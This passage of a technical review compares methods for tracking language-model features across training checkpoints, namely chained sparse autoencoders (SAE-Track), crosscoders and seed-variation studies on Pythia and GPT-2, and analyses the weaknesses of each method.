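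A single fixed SAE would also keep its indices, but it would not fit every stage of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, which turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An SAE trained on the final version of this matrix failed to reconstruct early versions. Separate SAEs at 32 checkpoints could each reconstruct their own version, but they needed many more active latents and did not share a numbering. SAE-Track is a compromise that adapts the dictionary to each checkpoint but keeps its numbering.

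### The training schedule

Xu and colleagues' main example is the residual stream just before layer 4 of Pythia-410M, in the version trained on the Pile without near-duplicates. The first SAE gets most of the training:

| Checkpoints | Training steps | Tokens for each SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (untrained network) | 300 million |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 5 million |
| 5 to 32 | 16 to 22,000 | 15 million |
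| Every fifth from 33 | Every 5,000 from 23,000 | 15 million |

The whole chain uses about 1.1 billion tokens, whereas training every SAE on 300 million would take about 17 billion. Each SAE needs only the current checkpoint and the previous SAE, so the chain could run while a language model is training.

### The continuity theorem

The method relies on activations changing little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single training step. Let θₜ be the weights below the chosen layer after step t, xₜ the activation vector for a fixed token in a fixed text, and η the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The theorem has three assumptions:

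- The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, never has a length above G.
- The layer is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, with constant L. This means that moving the weights by a distance d moves the activations by at most Ld.
- The learning rate is below ε/(LG), where ε is the largest change in activations one is willing to accept.

The bound then takes two lines:

‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ = η‖gradient‖ ≤ ηG

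‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ L‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG < ε

Over N steps the bound grows to NηLG, the worst case, in which every step pushes the activations the same way. If the steps pushed in independent random directions, the typical movement would grow only with the square root of N, about 32-fold over 1,000 steps and 71-fold over 5,000. Real training probably lies between the two. In both cases, the late SAEs in the chain have to adapt to far more change than the theorem's bound for one step, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse checkpoints make tracking harder.

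The learning rate of an existing model is already fixed (3 × 10⁻⁴ for Pythia-410M), so we can't choose it to suit ε. We can only use the theorem to find how large ε must be, and L can be enormous in a deep network. The first line of the proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. That line therefore doesn't apply as written, though a bound on the size of Adam's updates could replace it.

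The theorem also concerns activations, not latents. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a small change in the activations could make a different dictionary slightly better. Starting from the old weights will probably keep the SAE near the old dictionary. This closeness is useful for tracking, but it comes from how the SAE is trained.

### From words to concepts

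Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to different tokens with related meanings. For example, one feature might respond to both "authentication" and "getRole()" because both concern user authentication. They describe three phases of training:

1. In the initialization and warmup phase, token-level features already exist, and the other latents are noise. Even random weights turn the same word in similar surroundings into similar activation vectors, so an SAE can pick out the word. Random weights do not bring together different words with related meanings.
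2. In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form while token-level features persist.
3. In the convergent phase, both kinds settle into stable, interpretable forms.

In the plots, tokens belonging to the same concept-level feature move closer together at checkpoints 5, 10 and 15 (steps 16 to 5,000, within the first 3.5 percent of training). The clusters look stable by checkpoint 60 (step 50,000, about a third of the way through).

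Xu and colleagues also describe three patterns in what happens to individual latents. Maintaining latents keep responding to the same token. Grouping latents start as noise and come to respond to a token or a concept. Shifting latents start with one token and move to another token or to a concept. Their examples, given here with the latents' index numbers, show how different these histories can be:

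| Latent | Pattern | Untrained network | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61632 | Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| 36072 | Grouping | Mixed, including "infrastructure" and "Kim" | "compelling" and unrelated tokens | "compelling", "credible" |
| 30867 | Shifting to a concept | Words beginning with "Cat", such as "Cataldo" | "Catalan", "Louisa", "Louis" | Spanish names such as "Luis" and "Fernando" |
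| 40671 | Shifting to a token | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, "graisse" in French | "Function" |

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is. Xu and colleagues also exclude from their analysis latents that rarely or never fire.

The last two rows also show the main weakness of a carried index. Latent 40671 keeps the same number throughout, but "ignorance" and "Function" have no obvious connection, and the table gives no evidence that the network built one representation out of the other. The SAE may have reused the latent once it was no longer useful for "ignorance". "Shifting" therefore accurately describes the latent but may not describe any feature of the network.

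### Measuring how a feature forms

To find out whether features form suddenly or gradually, Xu and colleagues define a progress measure. They take the 25 tokens on which a latent fires most strongly at the final checkpoint, each in its original text, and follow those same tokens back through training. At each checkpoint t they compute

M(t) = S(t) − R(t)

S(t) = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(xⱼ(t), xₖ(t)), summed over all pairs j < k

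Here n is 25, so S is the average cosine similarity of 300 pairs of activation vectors. R is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. Subtracting R from S removes the similarity that all activations share. If S is 0.7 and R is 0.3, the measure is 0.4.

The measure is high from the start and fairly stable for token-level features, but it climbs gradually for concept-level features, and Xu and colleagues conclude that features form progressively. They found similar trends when they repeated the calculation on the SAE's latent values and with two measures of overlap between sets of active latents. They also report broadly consistent results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, for two sizes of GPT-2, and for four deeper layers of Pythia-410M.

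This is some of their strongest evidence, because the version based on activations uses an SAE only once, to choose the tokens at the final checkpoint, so the rise can't come from anything carried between SAEs. But choosing tokens this way favors a rise. A latent picks out tokens whose activations are alike at the end of training, so their similarity will tend to be lower at earlier checkpoints. The timing and shape of the curve are therefore more informative than the rise itself. This version also misses features that formed and vanished before the end of training.

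An average over pairs can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose each of the 25 tokens jumps suddenly into a tight cluster, each at a different time. If pairs inside the cluster have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, then S is 78/300, or 0.26, once 13 tokens have joined, and it rises smoothly to 1 as the rest join. A gradual rise in S can therefore show that a feature's tokens came together gradually as a set, but each token may still have joined abruptly.

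Repeated words can raise the measure too early. One latent in the study responds to forms of "utilize", and Xu and colleagues call such cases weak concept-level features. Suppose 10 of a latent's 25 tokens are "utilizing" and 15 are "utilized". Then 150 of the 300 pairs contain the same word twice and may be similar even in an untrained network, so S could start near 0.5 before the network has learned to connect the two forms. Xu and colleagues suggest that features lie on a spectrum from single tokens to broad concepts, but leave a formal account to later work.

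The measure failed at one point early in the training of a small GPT-2 model, when all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse. S can't exceed 1, so the measure can't exceed 1 − R, and with R at 0.98 even a perfectly formed feature would score at most 0.02. The chain of SAEs was also disrupted at that point, and they recommend starting to track features after the collapse. Only one of the models they tested had a severe collapse.

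### Directions that keep moving

Because latents keep their index, one can compare a latent's decoder direction at any checkpoint with its final direction. Xu and colleagues found that this similarity is typically fairly flat at first, rises sharply during the emergent phase and levels off late in training.

They count a feature as formed once it has the meaning it will keep to the end of training. By this definition, a maintaining latent such as the one for "information" is formed from the first checkpoint. Formed features kept changing direction even though their meaning stayed the same.

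The similarity has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, because there each direction is compared with itself. Even if a direction drifted at a steady rate until the last step, its similarity would approach 1, so evidence that directions settle has to come from the curve flattening before the end.

It is also unclear how much of the drift is specific to individual features. McCann's results for Pythia-70M suggest that much of it may be a rotation of the whole space, which changes every decoder direction but not the angles between them. Comparing the angle between the same two latents at different checkpoints would separate this rotation from other drift. The extra SAE training at each checkpoint could also add some drift, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because directional change also appears in crosscoders, which do not carry a dictionary from one checkpoint to the next.

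### How much continuity the starting weights create

An SAE may be able to fit new activations without moving its latents far. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed an SAE trained from random weights on activations from Gemma-2-2B. After 5 percent of its training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. That 5 percent was 25 million of 500 million tokens, more than SAE-Track uses to train any SAE after the first.

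Korznikov and colleagues then kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. For one type of SAE, this lowered explained variance only from 0.85 to 0.79. For another, a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted where they fired almost as well as they did without the constraint, scoring 0.88 instead of 0.90. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations well and have easily described latents even when its directions come mostly from its starting weights.

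These experiments weaken one of the checks on SAE-Track, although they did not involve a chain of checkpoints and a trained dictionary is a much better starting point than a random one. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last SAE in the chain. The two had similar loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and numbers of active latents. But those figures could agree even if the dictionaries contained very different latents. Matching the dictionaries latent by latent would be a more direct test.

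A common starting point can also create agreement between SAEs trained on different activations. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, successfully matched latents between neighboring layers of Gemma 2 models. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, all of those SAEs had started from the same random seed, and the good matches probably depended on it. Neighboring SAEs in SAE-Track share much more than a random seed.

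Running the chain in reverse, from the end of training back to the start, would instead test whether the forward chain's results depend on where it began. The first SAE in the forward chain learns from an untrained network, which has only token-level features, and every later SAE inherits something from it. A reverse chain would start with a dictionary that already contains concept-level latents. If these latents lost their meaning at the early checkpoints, the starting point alone would not explain why the forward chain lacks them there.

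Reversing the order couldn't rule out continuity caused by the starting weights, because each SAE in the reverse chain would also begin with its neighbor's weights. Both chains could preserve latents for longer than the network preserves the corresponding features. Agreement on the three phases would also be little evidence about any one latent's history. The two chains would have to link the same early latent to the same late one. Latent 40671 would be a good test, since there is no particular reason for a reverse chain that began with "Function" to end at "ignorance".

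### The limits of a fixed index

Xu and colleagues say that strictly tracking the features present at the start is not feasible, and describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features change. Some of the obstacles are in the network: token activations that were once distinct can overlap or merge during the emergent phase, and in some models the early collapse disrupts tracking. Others come from the measurement. Tracking would ideally follow small, continuous steps, but the checkpoints are too far apart for that. An SAE also selects its latents from a large pool of possible ones, so two runs on the same activations can select different ones. Finally, the last SAE need not keep the token-level latents it began with.

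One of their examples does look like a real change in a feature. Latent 20242 responds to the word "firm". In the untrained network, three of the six examples they list use the word for a company and three for something solid or resolute. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four of the six mean a company, and one of the other two is "a firm mattress". By the end of training, all six mean a company, as in "prestigious law firm". Xu and colleagues interpret this as the network learning to tell the senses apart, with the latent keeping only the more prominent one.

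The "firm" latent and the latent that went from "ignorance" to "Function" each kept its index, so evidence of continuity has to come from the firing patterns. If the "firm" latent fired equally strongly and equally often on both senses of the word at the start, and only on companies at the end, its activation similarity between the two checkpoints would be about 0.71. The similarity would be 0 for a latent that fired only on "ignorance" at the start and only on "Function" at the end. Checking this similarity for every index would take little work and catch the clearest cases of reuse.

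It would not show which latents, if any, now fire on the mattress examples. If the trained network still represents that sense of "firm", one or more other latents must now encode it. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so these already had an index and may have encoded something unrelated before. Finding them means searching the whole dictionary for latents that fire on the mattress examples, which brings back the matching problem that the fixed index was meant to avoid.

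## One shared set of latents for many checkpoints

A crosscoder also gives each latent a permanent index, but it learns a single set of latents from all the checkpoints at once instead of passing a dictionary from one to the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the architecture in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and used it to compare the layers of one model and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Other researchers then applied it to training checkpoints. Since there is no starting checkpoint, the choice of one can't affect the results. The results do depend on the design's built-in definition, which counts a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it fires on the same tokens in both.

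### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activation vectors of one token at n checkpoints. The encoder combines all of them into a single list of latent values z, and each checkpoint's decoder turns that list into an approximation of its own activations:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + … + Eₙxₙ + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜz + cₜ, for each checkpoint t

Latent j has one value zⱼ for the token but n decoder vectors dⱼₜ, one per checkpoint. Its direction can therefore change during training while its index stays the same. The loss is

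loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼₜ‖

The length ‖dⱼₜ‖ is the decoder norm of latent j at checkpoint t. An ordinary SAE fixes these lengths at 1. A crosscoder lets them vary but includes them as factors in the penalty, so halving a latent's values and doubling its decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged.

Suppose a feature has strength s on some token at checkpoint t, and the latent contributes zⱼ‖dⱼₜ‖ along the feature's direction. The part of the loss that depends on this contribution is

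(s − zⱼ‖dⱼₜ‖)² + λzⱼ‖dⱼₜ‖

If a feature has strength s at checkpoint t, the best contribution is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. When the feature is absent, s is zero, and any contribution would add both error and penalty. Training therefore pushes the norm at that checkpoint towards zero while leaving it large wherever the feature is strong. However, the norm can also be zero when a feature is present but weak. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 5 gets a contribution of 4.9, but a feature of strength 0.1 gets none.

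The sparsity penalty can add up the norms of a latent's decoder vectors, as above, or treat those vectors as one long vector and penalize its length. Penalizing the length barely discourages small norms. If a latent has norm 1 at one checkpoint, a norm of 0.05 at another raises the combined length by only 0.00125, but raises the sum by 0.05. Lindsey and colleagues therefore recommend the sum for finding features specific to one model or layer.

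Consider a latent with these decoder norms at four checkpoints, and a token on which its value is 2:

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Length of contribution | Above a threshold of 0.3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | No |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.3, the feature forms between checkpoints 2 and 3 and has a lifetime of two checkpoints. Any threshold from 0.05 up to 0.6 would give the same answer. But if the crosscoder had learned values four times as large and decoder vectors a quarter as long, the norms would be 0.005, 0.0125, 0.15 and 0.25. The feature would then never count as present, although every reconstruction and the whole loss would be unchanged. *Learning to Read Out*, whose crosscoder reconstructs weights instead of activations, likewise notes that only the shape of a norm's trajectory is meaningful,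 not its height. Dividing each trajectory by its own maximum before applying a threshold removes the problem.

### Pythia's features at 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, and 12 spread over the rest of training. They used up to 98,304 latents for a middle layer of Pythia-160M and 32,768 for a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens. At each checkpoint, it reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents.

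Most latents had one of two histories. Initialization features were already present in the untrained network. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times, some abruptly and some gradually. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features dated from initialization. Early layers respond largely to single tokens, so this fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that an untrained network already has token-level features.

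Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its decoder norm exceeded 0.3, and found that most emergent features were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 of the 32, or 66 percent. The figure is hard to compare between features, though, because the checkpoints are concentrated in early training. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and never fades lasts for 90 percent of training but is present at only 38 percent of the checkpoints. One that forms at step 1,000 and is gone by step 10,000 is present at 28 percent of them, even though it lasts for only 6 percent of training.

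Feature directions also seem to change at step 1,000. On average, an emergent feature's direction before that step is nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, and it then turns more slowly. The early directions are doubtful because emergent features' decoder vectors have almost no length before step 1,000, and the direction of such a short vector may mean little. The slower turning afterwards may be exaggerated, because all 32 decoders started from the same random matrix, which could make directions at different checkpoints look more alike than they are. Stecher and colleagues, who trained their SAEs separately, found that directions at step 1,000 were close to random relative to the final ones.

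Other measurements support the timing better. *Learning to Read Out* fitted its crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, and in three Pythia models that matrix reorganized most between step 512 and about step 1,600. Ge and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with simple token statistics. Early in training, the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss approached the lowest loss possible from those statistics alone. They propose that the model learns these statistics first and only then begins to build features. The exact timing probably depends on the training settings. When *Learning to Read Out* trained small models with a higher learning rate for the unembedding matrix alone, the matrix developed earlier.

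More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). The correlation between this score and the time of a feature's peak was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time. The order was clearer among known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

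All of these results rely on the decoder norm as a measure of a feature's strength, and Ge and colleagues tested that measure. For each latent in a smaller crosscoder, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, at each checkpoint to predict from the network's activations which tokens the latent fired on. The probe should make fewer errors at checkpoints where the network represents the feature more strongly. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that the norm follows the rise and fall of a feature. It doesn't show how low the norm must be for a feature to count as absent, so it gives no particular support to 0.3 as a threshold.

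To find out which latents matter for a task, Ge and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a singular or plural subject. They multiplied the difference in a latent's value between the two sentences by an estimate of how much that value affects the model's preference for the right verb. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns became important before latents that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. The most important latent also changed during training. Removing a few dozen of the top latents disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those restored it. On a task that requires working out which of two named people receives something, removing the top latents also harmed performance, but keeping only those was not enough to restore it.

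The two broad histories also appeared in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random starts and in a GPT-2 model. They appeared again when Ge and colleagues used a different collection of text, and when they used 16 checkpoints instead of 32. Ge and colleagues scale activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. Early in GPT-2's training, vectors that encode a token's position make up most of that length, so the initialization features seem weak at first and peak later. A decoder norm therefore measures a feature's strength relative to the rest of the activations, and it can rise because something else has shrunk.

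### When a latent matters for a task

A latent can have a large decoder norm without contributing to the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared a latent's effect on the task at different checkpoints. They studied models of about a billion parameters from three families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each model, they picked checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of those checkpoints. One Pythia triplet covers the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training).

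The tasks test whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. For each sentence opening, the measure is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A latent's indirect effect at checkpoint t is the change in m from setting the latent to zero:

IEₜ = m(latent removed) − m(latent kept)

A positive effect means that the latent had been helping. Removing thousands of latents one at a time would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, averaged over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero. The relative indirect effect is then each checkpoint's share of the total:

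relative effect at t = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

Latent 7489 in the Pythia triplet responds to the singular noun "woman", and its relative effects on this task are 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. These are shares of its total effect across the three checkpoints, and they would be the same if all three effects were twice as large. The latent had its largest effect at the first checkpoint, a much smaller one at 4 billion tokens, and a larger one again at the last. The network may have represented "woman" throughout and relied on other latents to choose the verb at the middle checkpoint, so the drop doesn't show that the feature vanished and returned.

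Two details of the calculation can distort the shares. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared between them. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a latent with average effects of 0.09 and 0.11 at two checkpoints would get shares of 0 and 1, as though it mattered only at the second.

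They checked the metric by removing, one at a time, the ten most important latents for each of four English agreement tasks and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. For Pythia, the ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with a similar ratio of decoder norms. For OLMo, the averages were 0.952 and 0.843. The metric should be expected to do better, since it estimates this damage and was also used to choose the latents they tested. The comparison is more useful for showing how misleading decoder norms can be. In one task, the decoder-norm ratio's correlation with the damage was only 0.316 for the two earliest Pythia checkpoints.

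On the English tasks, Pythia's accuracy rose from chance, about 50 percent, at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion. The latents that mattered early often responded to particular words or word endings, such as "-ists" or "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, broader latents had appeared, including one for plural nouns that mostly describe people. Accuracy then changed little, but the latents behind it kept changing. Those that mattered mainly at the end included one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". OLMo changed similarly over a longer period. BLOOM, a multilingual model, also developed features that serve several languages.

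Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a shift from specific tokens to grammatical abstractions, but of the nine latents that mattered mainly at the end of Pythia's training, two respond to line breaks and one has no clear interpretation. The crosscoder also reconstructs the final checkpoint less well than the earlier ones. Replacing the network's activations with the reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Some of what the final network uses for agreement may therefore be missing from the latents.

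### One firing pattern for the whole of training

Every decoder in a crosscoder receives the same latent values, so a latent can't show a feature changing what it responds to. The "firm" latent that Xu and colleagues tracked first responded to both senses of the word and later only to companies. To represent this change, a crosscoder would need one latent for companies, whose norm stays high, and another for the remaining uses, whose norm falls towards zero. One feature would appear to persist and another to disappear, with no sign that a broad feature had narrowed.

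The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues allow a partial exception. A latent fires at a checkpoint only if its value multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold, which starts at 0.1. If a latent's norms at four checkpoints are 0.02, 0.05, 0.6 and 1.0 and the threshold is 0.1, it fires at the last two checkpoints on tokens where its value is 1, at the last three where its value is 3, and at all four where its value is 10. As the norm grows, the latent fires on more tokens, starting with those where its value is highest. It can therefore represent a feature that widens or narrows in that fixed order, but not one that moves from "ignorance" to "Function", as one of the latents in SAE-Track did.

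Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder won't combine unrelated features in one latent, because their different firing patterns would make the reconstruction worse. That is reasonable when the patterns do differ, but a single latent can cover both an old representation and its replacement if the two fire on similar inputs. This would make convergence look like descent, as a chain of matches can. Only the latent's direction would change, and directions change during training anyway.

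The encoder also reads later checkpoints when it sets a latent's value for an earlier one. Suppose a latent fires on Spanish names because the final network recognizes them. If penalty and other latents are ignored, the best decoder vector at checkpoint t is

dₜ = E[zxₜ] / E[z²]

where E is the average over tokens, and xₜ is measured from the decoder's constant term. This vector has some length whenever early activations on those tokens point, on average, in a common direction. A few frequent names could produce that by themselves, long before the network treats Spanish names as a group. The probe test is a better guide here, because a probe has to separate the names from other tokens using only that checkpoint's activations.

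Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, acknowledge the same limit for comparisons between two models. They can't distinguish a latent that is new after fine-tuning from an old one that now fires on different text, and regard this as an open problem.

### Features that only look exclusive

A norm near zero in one of two models suggests, but does not prove, that a latent represents something only the other model has. In their original note, Lindsey and colleagues found that the million latents of a crosscoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model fell into three clear groups: four to five thousand specific to each model, and the rest shared. Minder and colleagues trained a similar crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It had 3,176 latents whose norm in the base model was at most a fifth of their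 norm in the chat model, but most of these represented things present in both models.

They identify two causes. The first, complete shrinkage, follows from the formula for the best contribution, in which the penalty can reduce a feature's contribution to zero in the model where it is weak. The second, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is a sum. Suppose both models have a feature, and a shared latent represents it with value 2 and norms 1 and 1. Its penalty is 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ. Two separate latents, each with value 2, could represent the feature instead, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1. Each has a penalty of 2λ, so the total is again 4λ. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, even though each separate latent makes the feature look exclusive to one model.

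Minder and colleagues test for both problems with a method they call latent scaling. It takes what a latent contributes to the chat model's activations and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations x:

β = Σ z(d · x) / Σ z²‖d‖²

Here d is the latent's decoder vector in the chat model, and the sums run over tokens. Dividing β by the corresponding value for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally. The same calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, because the missing feature remains in the error. Applying it to the base model's reconstruction detects decoupling, because other latents have supplied the feature.

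Their remedy is to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the largest latent values in a batch of tokens, after scaling each by the sum of its decoder norms. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak norm to zero. Because the number of values kept is limited, two separate latents also take up two places where a shared one would take up one. In this crosscoder, most of the latents that looked specific to the chat model passed the test. Minder and colleagues also added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the selected latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the crosscoder trained with the penalty, the norms did not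 identify the more important half.

These findings matter for checkpoints because Bayazit and colleagues used the original penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific latents may represent features that other checkpoints share. Their metric doesn't correct for this, because removing a latent with no decoder norm at a checkpoint has no effect there, even if another latent represents the same feature. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which reduces shrinkage in strong features. But the penalty is still nearly proportional to size for weak features, and it is still summed over checkpoints, so splitting one lasting feature into an early latent and a late one adds no penalty. They point out that such splitting would waste room in the dictionary, but that matters less as dictionaries grow, and they did find a few concepts split among several latents over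 time.

Latent scaling may not carry over easily to training checkpoints, because it assumes that a feature has about the same direction in both models. That is plausible for a base model and its chat version, but directions rotate across checkpoints, and β could be near zero for a feature that is present but points elsewhere. The probes of Ge and colleagues avoid this by fitting a new direction at each checkpoint, so they would make a better test of latents that seem to appear from nothing.

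A norm can also be misleadingly large. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders that span the layers of a model, including Pythia-410M. The crosscoders' latents had similar norms across all layers but functionally depended on only two layers on average. It is unknown whether the same happens across checkpoints, but a lifetime measured by norm alone could overstate how long a feature was in use.

### Reserving latents for one model

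Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, start from the opposite concern, that ordinary crosscoders find too few exclusive features. Training favors shared latents because they reduce the reconstruction error of both models, while a latent exclusive to one model reduces only that model's error. In their experiments with artificial data, every type of crosscoder learned exclusive features later than shared ones.

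Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part reads and reconstructs only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third handles both. A latent reserved for A has a decoder norm of exactly zero in B, and B's reconstruction error doesn't affect it. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the new design recovered more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary was small. But it usually also labeled more shared features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because they want to find risky differences between models, and missing one is worse than a false alarm.

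On real models from two different developers, both designs explained 81.7 percent of the variance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) likewise found nearly identical training errors for the two designs when comparing a base model with a version trained to use tools. Reconstruction quality therefore can't show which design better describes the difference between two models. The exclusive latents also varied between training runs with different random seeds. Of the features Jiralerspong and Bricken examined closely, one appeared in all three runs, while others appeared in only two.

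The design is less suitable for following a model through training. Jiralerspong and Bricken report trouble using it in preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions, and neighboring checkpoints are even more alike. The number of parts also grows quickly. With 32 checkpoints, there are 528 unbroken periods during which a feature could exist, and each needs its own reserved latents. The researcher also has to choose the size of each part in advance. If 5 percent of the latents are reserved for one checkpoint, 5 percent will be exclusive to it whatever the network has learned, so the design can't be used to count the features that appear or disappear.

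### The cost of adding checkpoints

Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder matrices, so memory and computing time grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so with 98,304 latents each checkpoint adds about 151 million weights. For 32 checkpoints the total is 4.8 billion, about 30 times the size of the language model. Training on 800 million tokens means processing 25.6 billion activation vectors. According to Lindsey and colleagues, joint training takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE of the same width for each checkpoint, so the shared index adds little computation.

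Comparing a few checkpoints takes modest compute. Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three. But a crosscoder is harder to extend than SAE-Track, which needs only the newest checkpoint and the previous SAE. A new checkpoint's activations would enter the shared encoder and could change the value of every latent, so fully including the checkpoint requires retraining the crosscoder. The retrained latents may then divide up the earlier checkpoints' activations differently.

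## How much change appears when the network has not changed

Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same checkpoint from different random weights, then matches their latents as though they came from two checkpoints. The network is identical, so every unmatched latent is a false birth or a false disappearance. The share of unmatched latents is the method's noise floor. Unmatched latents between two different checkpoints are evidence of change in the network only if their share exceeds this floor.

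### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose ran this comparison on the sixth feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order each time, and varied only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They counted latents as shared under the strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues also used, with a cutoff of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder similarity. Two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents, compared with 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

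Many of the latents with no match in the other SAE, which was trained on the same network, had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5 percent accuracy which texts activated it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

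Training more SAEs recovered the missing latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would have had no match. So some latents must be matched reliably and others hardly ever.

The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more latents with each other than did TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest values for each token. Longer training raised the overlap, while a larger k or dictionary lowered it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss with many local optima, and suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may make this worse.

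### Reappearance across 96 runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how reliably individual latents reappear. They took one SAE as the reference and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but the rates clustered near 0 and 1. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

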